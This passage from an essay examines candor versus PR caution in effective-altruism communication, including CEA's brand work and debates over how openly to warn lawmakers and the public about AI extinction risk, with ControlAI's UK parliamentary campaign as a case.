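One commenter under Besceli's post found both sides so abstract that it was hard to tell whether they disagreed, and asked for specific examples. Anna Salamon's 2021 essay *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not* helps in constructing one, because it distinguishes two activities that people easily confuse. Someone who protects a reputation keeps to certain standards of conduct and tries to be known for doing so. Someone who manages PR tries to predict which words or actions will upset people and avoids those. Salamon thinks protecting a reputation usually goes well, while managing PR is driven by imagined dangers and tends to stop people from communicating anything. One later reviewer agreed that, of the two tasks, only protecting a reputation has limits, but was less sure that everyone who manages PR becomes fearful.

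Salamon puts "brand" on the good side, along with "reputation" and "honor", so her essay doesn't condemn CEA's brand work in itself. In a comment on the EA Forum, she wrote that she wanted a community whose members attend to the parts of their reputation they care about, but don't worry about PR as such.

Suppose CEA discovers that graduates of a career course it advertised widely ended up in the same kinds of jobs as similar applicants who didn't get a place. The course made no difference, and that result could put off donors. The people in this debate haven't discussed such a case, but their general positions suggest what they would do.

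MacAskill would probably publish the finding, because it is true and useful to anyone who runs a similar course. He would let CEA word it carefully and explain, for instance, that the sample was small.

CEA might well publish the finding too. It has reported missing its own goals for the brand, and it keeps a public page of its mistakes. *Red teaming CEA's community building work* says that CEA updated that page shortly before the critique came out, adding some problems that the critique had listed as missing. The critic welcomed the update, though CEA added those problems only after an outsider had raised them. "Honest and positive" messaging would be more likely to affect where CEA published the finding than whether it did. CEA could put it in a long annual review and leave the course's web page full of success stories.

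Besceli would object to that, since he wants CEA to inform people, not persuade them. Dorn might reply that newcomers don't read evaluations, but this one would obviously be useful to people deciding whether to spend weeks on a course, and a single sentence on the sign-up page would be enough to report it. Besceli would also want to know whether the staff who ran the course had been under pressure to report career changes, and he would probably think that removing any such pressure mattered more than the announcement.

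Salamon's approach works here only if CEA has a standard definite enough that people could tell when CEA broke it. A commenter under *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* complained that its principles were too vague, and asked what "recognition of tradeoffs" would involve doing. The standard also has to be a good one. The gentleman of 1800 who fought a duel for his honor, one of Salamon's own examples, was keeping to a standard too. A promise to publish every course evaluation, made before anyone knows the results, would be definite enough, but staff who expect an embarrassing result might then choose not to evaluate the course at all.

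## How openly to speak about AI risk

Many people who work on AI risk think advanced AI could kill everyone, and some want governments to stop companies from building it. They disagree about whether to say this to officials and the public, or to lead with milder claims and policies that officials and AI companies are more likely to accept.

This dispute is older than MacAskill's October 2025 post, which covers only part of it. He complained that EA's communicators played down AI, but did not discuss what a policy adviser should tell a senator about human extinction. An adviser who keeps quiet about extinction may be protecting a bill, or her own access to the senator's office, rather than EA's brand.

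An early version of the argument was about recruitment. In June 2022 Claire Zabel, then a grantmaker at the EA-aligned funder Open Philanthropy, advised people who recruit for work on existential risk to talk more about the risk and about transformative technology, and less about EA and longtermism. Following her advice would make someone more open about the danger but less open about the movement. MacAskill quoted it in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* and thought it may have been right in 2022, but that FTX and the excitement about AI had since led people to play down EA too much. Zabel agreed in a comment, adding that most of EA's intellectual core still hold its values and work hard on problems such as AI risk, though outsiders can't always see this because those people have gone quiet in EA spaces.

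### The case for full candor

Connor Leahy and Gabe (2023) argued aggressively for candor in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture, and the two had discussed a halt to AGI with safety researchers, investors and politicians. They kept hearing that a halt would be best but was infeasible, and that people who asked for one would be taken less seriously when they proposed something feasible. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back if their safeguards fall short. Leahy and Gabe said that safety researchers praised these policies loudly while keeping quiet about their private wish for a halt. As a result, they wrote, people had often told them that they were a minority voice.

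On this account, each person stays quiet because the view lies outside the Overton window, and their collective silence keeps it there. The essay tells them, "YOU ARE the Overton window". Leahy and Gabe accepted that the first people to speak would suffer for it, and hoped that well-known organizations would go first so that others would suffer less when they followed.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), returned to the subject in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a June 2025 essay for MIRI that he also posted on the forum LessWrong. He argued that listeners copy a speaker's attitude, so people who sound ashamed of their fears teach others to dismiss those fears. He also thought mild proposals arouse suspicion, because listeners would expect someone who believes AI may kill everyone to ask for more than annual safety reports.

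Soares described SB 1047, the California bill, as asking for roughly that. He had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had never understood what it was for, citing remarks by Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance that regulation would help China or entrench big technology companies. He admitted that the episode didn't show which of them was right, since each could fit it to what he already believed.

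Soares's newer evidence came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he was about to publish with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This was a good result, since Soares had expected that group to be harder to win over, and his friend from SB 1047 said the endorsements were changing their picture of what Washington would accept. But Soares was also asking readers to pre-order the book, and he acknowledged that the evidence was partly filtered. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. His friend still wasn't sure that a bolder SB 1047 would have done better, because a message that works in 2025 might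 have failed in 2023.

Understanding the danger doesn't determine what a politician will do about it. After Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real problem, but some of Soares's friends took the answer to mean that Vance was set on a suicidal race.

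### Lying, omission, emphasis and moderation

Leahy and Gabe counted hiding one's beliefs as lying when it predictably misleads people. This definition covers several kinds of behavior that deserve different responses.

Suppose an adviser thinks AI has a 20% chance of taking control from humanity and a 5% chance of helping terrorists start a catastrophic pandemic. She meets a senator about an AI bill. If he asks about a takeover and she says it doesn't worry her, she is lying. If she talks only about pandemics and he doesn't ask about other risks, she has omitted her main concern. If she spends one minute on takeover and twenty on pandemics, she has disclosed both risks but emphasized pandemics. Her colleague, who puts the chance of takeover at 1%, could talk only about pandemics without hiding anything. A senator or critic who hears only that talk can't tell the colleague's sincere moderation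 from the adviser's omission.

A commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* had interviewed policy workers while evaluating a grant. The commenter guessed that many of them feared an AI takeover most but talked about AI-designed bioweapons because officials found those easier to believe. The commenter did not consider this a lie, since the workers really were worried about bioweapons, but found it disturbing that officials might get no serious warning from the people best placed to give one.

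Many readers rejected the wider definition of lying. One pointed out that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference. A follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, expresses disappointment in readers who replied that lies of omission are not lies. Those readers are right about ordinary usage, but an omission can still do a lot of harm. A senator who hears only about pandemics may back a bill that does nothing about the danger his adviser thinks is four times as likely.

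Even when someone answers a direct question, it can be hard to tell whether they are lying or just leaving something out. At a Senate hearing, Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, how much risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said that he didn't know, called it a really difficult question, and recommended testing standards and controls on computing power. One commenter who thought they knew his views considered the answer misleading, though Matheny may have been unsure. Another was disappointed but thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie.

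Leahy and Gabe also underestimated how often moderate views were sincere. They had singled out Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose work shaped responsible scaling policies, for "the loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and politically hard, so governments would probably need clearer evidence first. Another commenter thought scaling policies enforced by a regulator could bring the risk below 5%, and that many of the people Leahy and Gabe were attacking believed something similar. Someone who believes that can support such policies without secretly wanting a halt. But one reader volunteered that they would press a button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, so at least some people did hold the view Leahy and Gabe wanted to hear.

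### The case for discipline

Policy workers defend caution mainly by pointing to how governments work. Olivia Jimenez, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, said in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* that she used to give a speech very similar to Leahy's. After moving to Washington, she became more sympathetic to people working with government, and the talk of lying and cowardice felt "off". She also wanted researchers to be able to work without constantly announcing their beliefs.

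The commenter who had interviewed policy workers said they feared that inexperienced advocates would make it harder for established groups to be taken seriously. Congressional staff are busy and judge a proposal partly by who brings it. If enthusiastic newcomers pitch a licensing scheme without knowing which coalitions matter, the staff listen politely and laugh about it later. An established group that brings a similar scheme six months later then has to overcome that bad impression. The commenter thought this effect was real, and had heard second-hand of one person in Washington who lost standing by admitting to serious concern about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

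This is a good argument for learning how Congress works before visiting, but a weaker one for avoiding the subject of extinction, since a well-prepared visitor can raise it without making the newcomers' mistakes. The commenter also suspected that policy workers pressured one another to sound alike, which would stop the Overton window from moving even if each had judged their own audience correctly.

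Backlash is a more serious worry when people are candid about their preferred policy. In his reply to Rob Bensinger (2025), *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill described trying to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The potential donor took the risk of AI takeover very seriously, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered hopeless, and were annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was a big factor. This is one conversation, and the cause is a guess, but the story describes a large and specific loss.

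A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay made the same distinction using climate change. The commenter argued that scientists helped the cause by saying publicly that the risk was real, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy hurt it. On this view, AI researchers should be open about catastrophic risk but have no duty to call for a halt that they consider bad policy. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) went further, arguing that researchers should say that a saner world would agree not to build such dangerous systems until someone knows how to do so safely. It said they could still save political capital by not calling the present situation insane.

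Soares similarly conceded that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash. By "cowardice" he meant hiding the content of one's beliefs. One reply to his essay added that speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when their audience doesn't find it obvious.

### The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book came out in September 2025. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarized the book's central claim that leading AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that governments should agree to stop the race and should monitor the advanced chips that AI development needs.

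In a review on X, MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important" but was disappointed by the book's arguments. He thought it relied too heavily on an analogy between training AI and evolution, and left out the period when roughly human-level AI could help researchers make the next systems safe. He considered the book's proposal extremely unlikely to happen, possibly harmful if done badly, and a distraction from more practical work.

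Bensinger, who works at MIRI, took this to mean that MacAskill wanted governments to sit back and let companies race. Several people told him he had misread the review. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, at first thought the description was a "ridiculous straw man", but then realized Bensinger was sincerely confused. Bensinger accepted he had been overconfident, but still thought MacAskill had been "cagey or spin-y".

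MacAskill said he hadn't meant to be. He put the risk at 1–10%, depending on definitions, and wanted to pursue many technical and political measures at once. He conceded that he had worded his sentence about regulation poorly and had some sympathy with the complaint that he hadn't sounded worried enough. He was happy to say that having the option to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable. In the LessWrong discussion of the same post, Bensinger said he would have liked the review dramatically more if it had included that sentence.

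A month before MacAskill criticized the PR mentality, a reader accused him of presenting his own views selectively in a book review. The review had left out a belief that mattered to its readers, apparently by accident. He had written about where he disagreed with the book, as reviewers do. More than a hundred thousand people saw the post, and most of them wouldn't have known his other opinions.

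Mowshowitz went further in his November response to MacAskill, writing that leading EAs, including MacAskill and CEA's Zach Robinson, had decided the book looked bad for EA and abandoned it. He called this a clear case of PR thinking but offered no evidence of such a decision. One commenter replied that MacAskill's review showed he cared whether the book's arguments supported its claims. Another thought Mowshowitz sounded unable to imagine anyone honestly disagreeing with the book.

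The commenters have the stronger case about MacAskill. His objections were specific enough for Bensinger to answer at length, and he has volunteered opinions he would have kept to himself if he were guarding his image among AI safety researchers. For example, he told Bensinger that he leaned toward thinking faster AI progress at the moment was mildly good, partly because it would give society more warning before the most dangerous period. His critics were also asking for a kind of messaging, since they wanted him to spend less time on flaws and more on points of agreement so that readers would come away worried about AI.

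Robinson's case is less clear. He wrote that he took the risk seriously but that the authors were wrong to present doom as inevitable, although the book says people can still prevent it by not building superintelligence. He engaged less with its arguments, and on LinkedIn he titled his comments an "Effective Altruism" take, which invited people to read them as the movement's position. One reader suspected him of trying to look moderate. Another disagreed with him but said anyone with his view would write something similar, even after reading the book carefully. Robinson was also a trustee of the body that helps oversee the AI company Anthropic, so a suspicious reader might propose motives other than brand management.

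Reviewers who don't lead a movement raised some of the same complaints. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier work but less coherent, with examples that didn't quite make sense and premises that it never fully explained. A reviewer who values candor has to say so if a book's arguments are weak, even when the book draws attention to a danger the reviewer also fears.

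### Briefing lawmakers about extinction

The campaign group ControlAI has tried speaking candidly to British politicians about AI risk. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, described the results in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. ControlAI asked the politicians to support a short statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI.

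When the group first showed them the statement, staffers and members of Parliament (MPs) said nobody would sign anything containing that word. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. The first ten were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50 had signed, signatories began introducing their colleagues. This fits Leahy and Gabe's prediction that speaking becomes easier as more people do it.

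The insiders' forecast was badly wrong, which should make people more skeptical of similar warnings. But the statement is milder than the briefings. It cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders who have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so a politician can sign without giving a personal estimate of the risk. Signatories call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, and the statement does not mention a ban. García Martínez wrote that ControlAI focused more directly on prohibition once lawmakers understood the issue better. The campaign therefore spoke frankly about the danger while introducing its proposed remedy gradually, much as the commenter who made the climate analogy recommended.

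lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counted 125 signatories by May 5, 2026. About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. The post, written with a co-author, compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it among the fastest. Both authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declared the conflict of interest. Their figures allow a stricter comparison with two campaigns that also recruited MPs, Zero Hour on climate and the People's Pledge on a referendum about the European Union:

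| Campaign | Signatories | Period | All signatories per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | about 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | about 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |

ControlAI's lead depends on counting members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. Among MPs alone, it recruited no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. The result is still impressive, because ControlAI had a much less familiar cause, no contacts in Parliament and only about three people working on British lawmakers.

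None of these campaigns shows what a milder AI message would have achieved. The politicians who accepted a meeting may have been unusually open to the subject, and García Martínez noted that deepfakes and visible AI progress were making the subject more urgent anyway. Signatures also don't amount to legislation. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* noted that such bills very rarely pass. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers supported the campaign, which gives no sign of rapid growth since May, though the wording is imprecise.

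A better test would randomly assign lawmakers to hear about either extinction or a milder risk such as fraud or bioweapons, make the same request of both groups, and check months later what they had done. Before-and-after surveys can't replace this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026, about the size of the risk, their confidence and how much priority it deserved. Such a survey can measure whether a talk changed the minds of people who chose to attend, but it can't compare a frank message with a cautious one because everyone heard the same talk.

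### Public concern

Opinion polls show that many Americans worry about AI, including about whether it could threaten human survival. Advocates of candor can't take credit for this concern, because polls measure the combined effect of everything Americans experienced in those years. They heard both blunt and cautious warnings, used AI at work, worried about their jobs and read about AI's failures. Even a sharp rise in concern after the book's publication would be hard to credit to the book, since new AI models were appearing in the same months.

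The polls are more useful for judging the risks of speaking candidly today. An adviser who mentions human survival to a senator is raising a worry that many of his voters share, so she has less reason to fear sounding eccentric. The polls are less reassuring if she asks for a worldwide halt, because a person can worry about AI and still think, like MacAskill's donor, that a halt will never happen.
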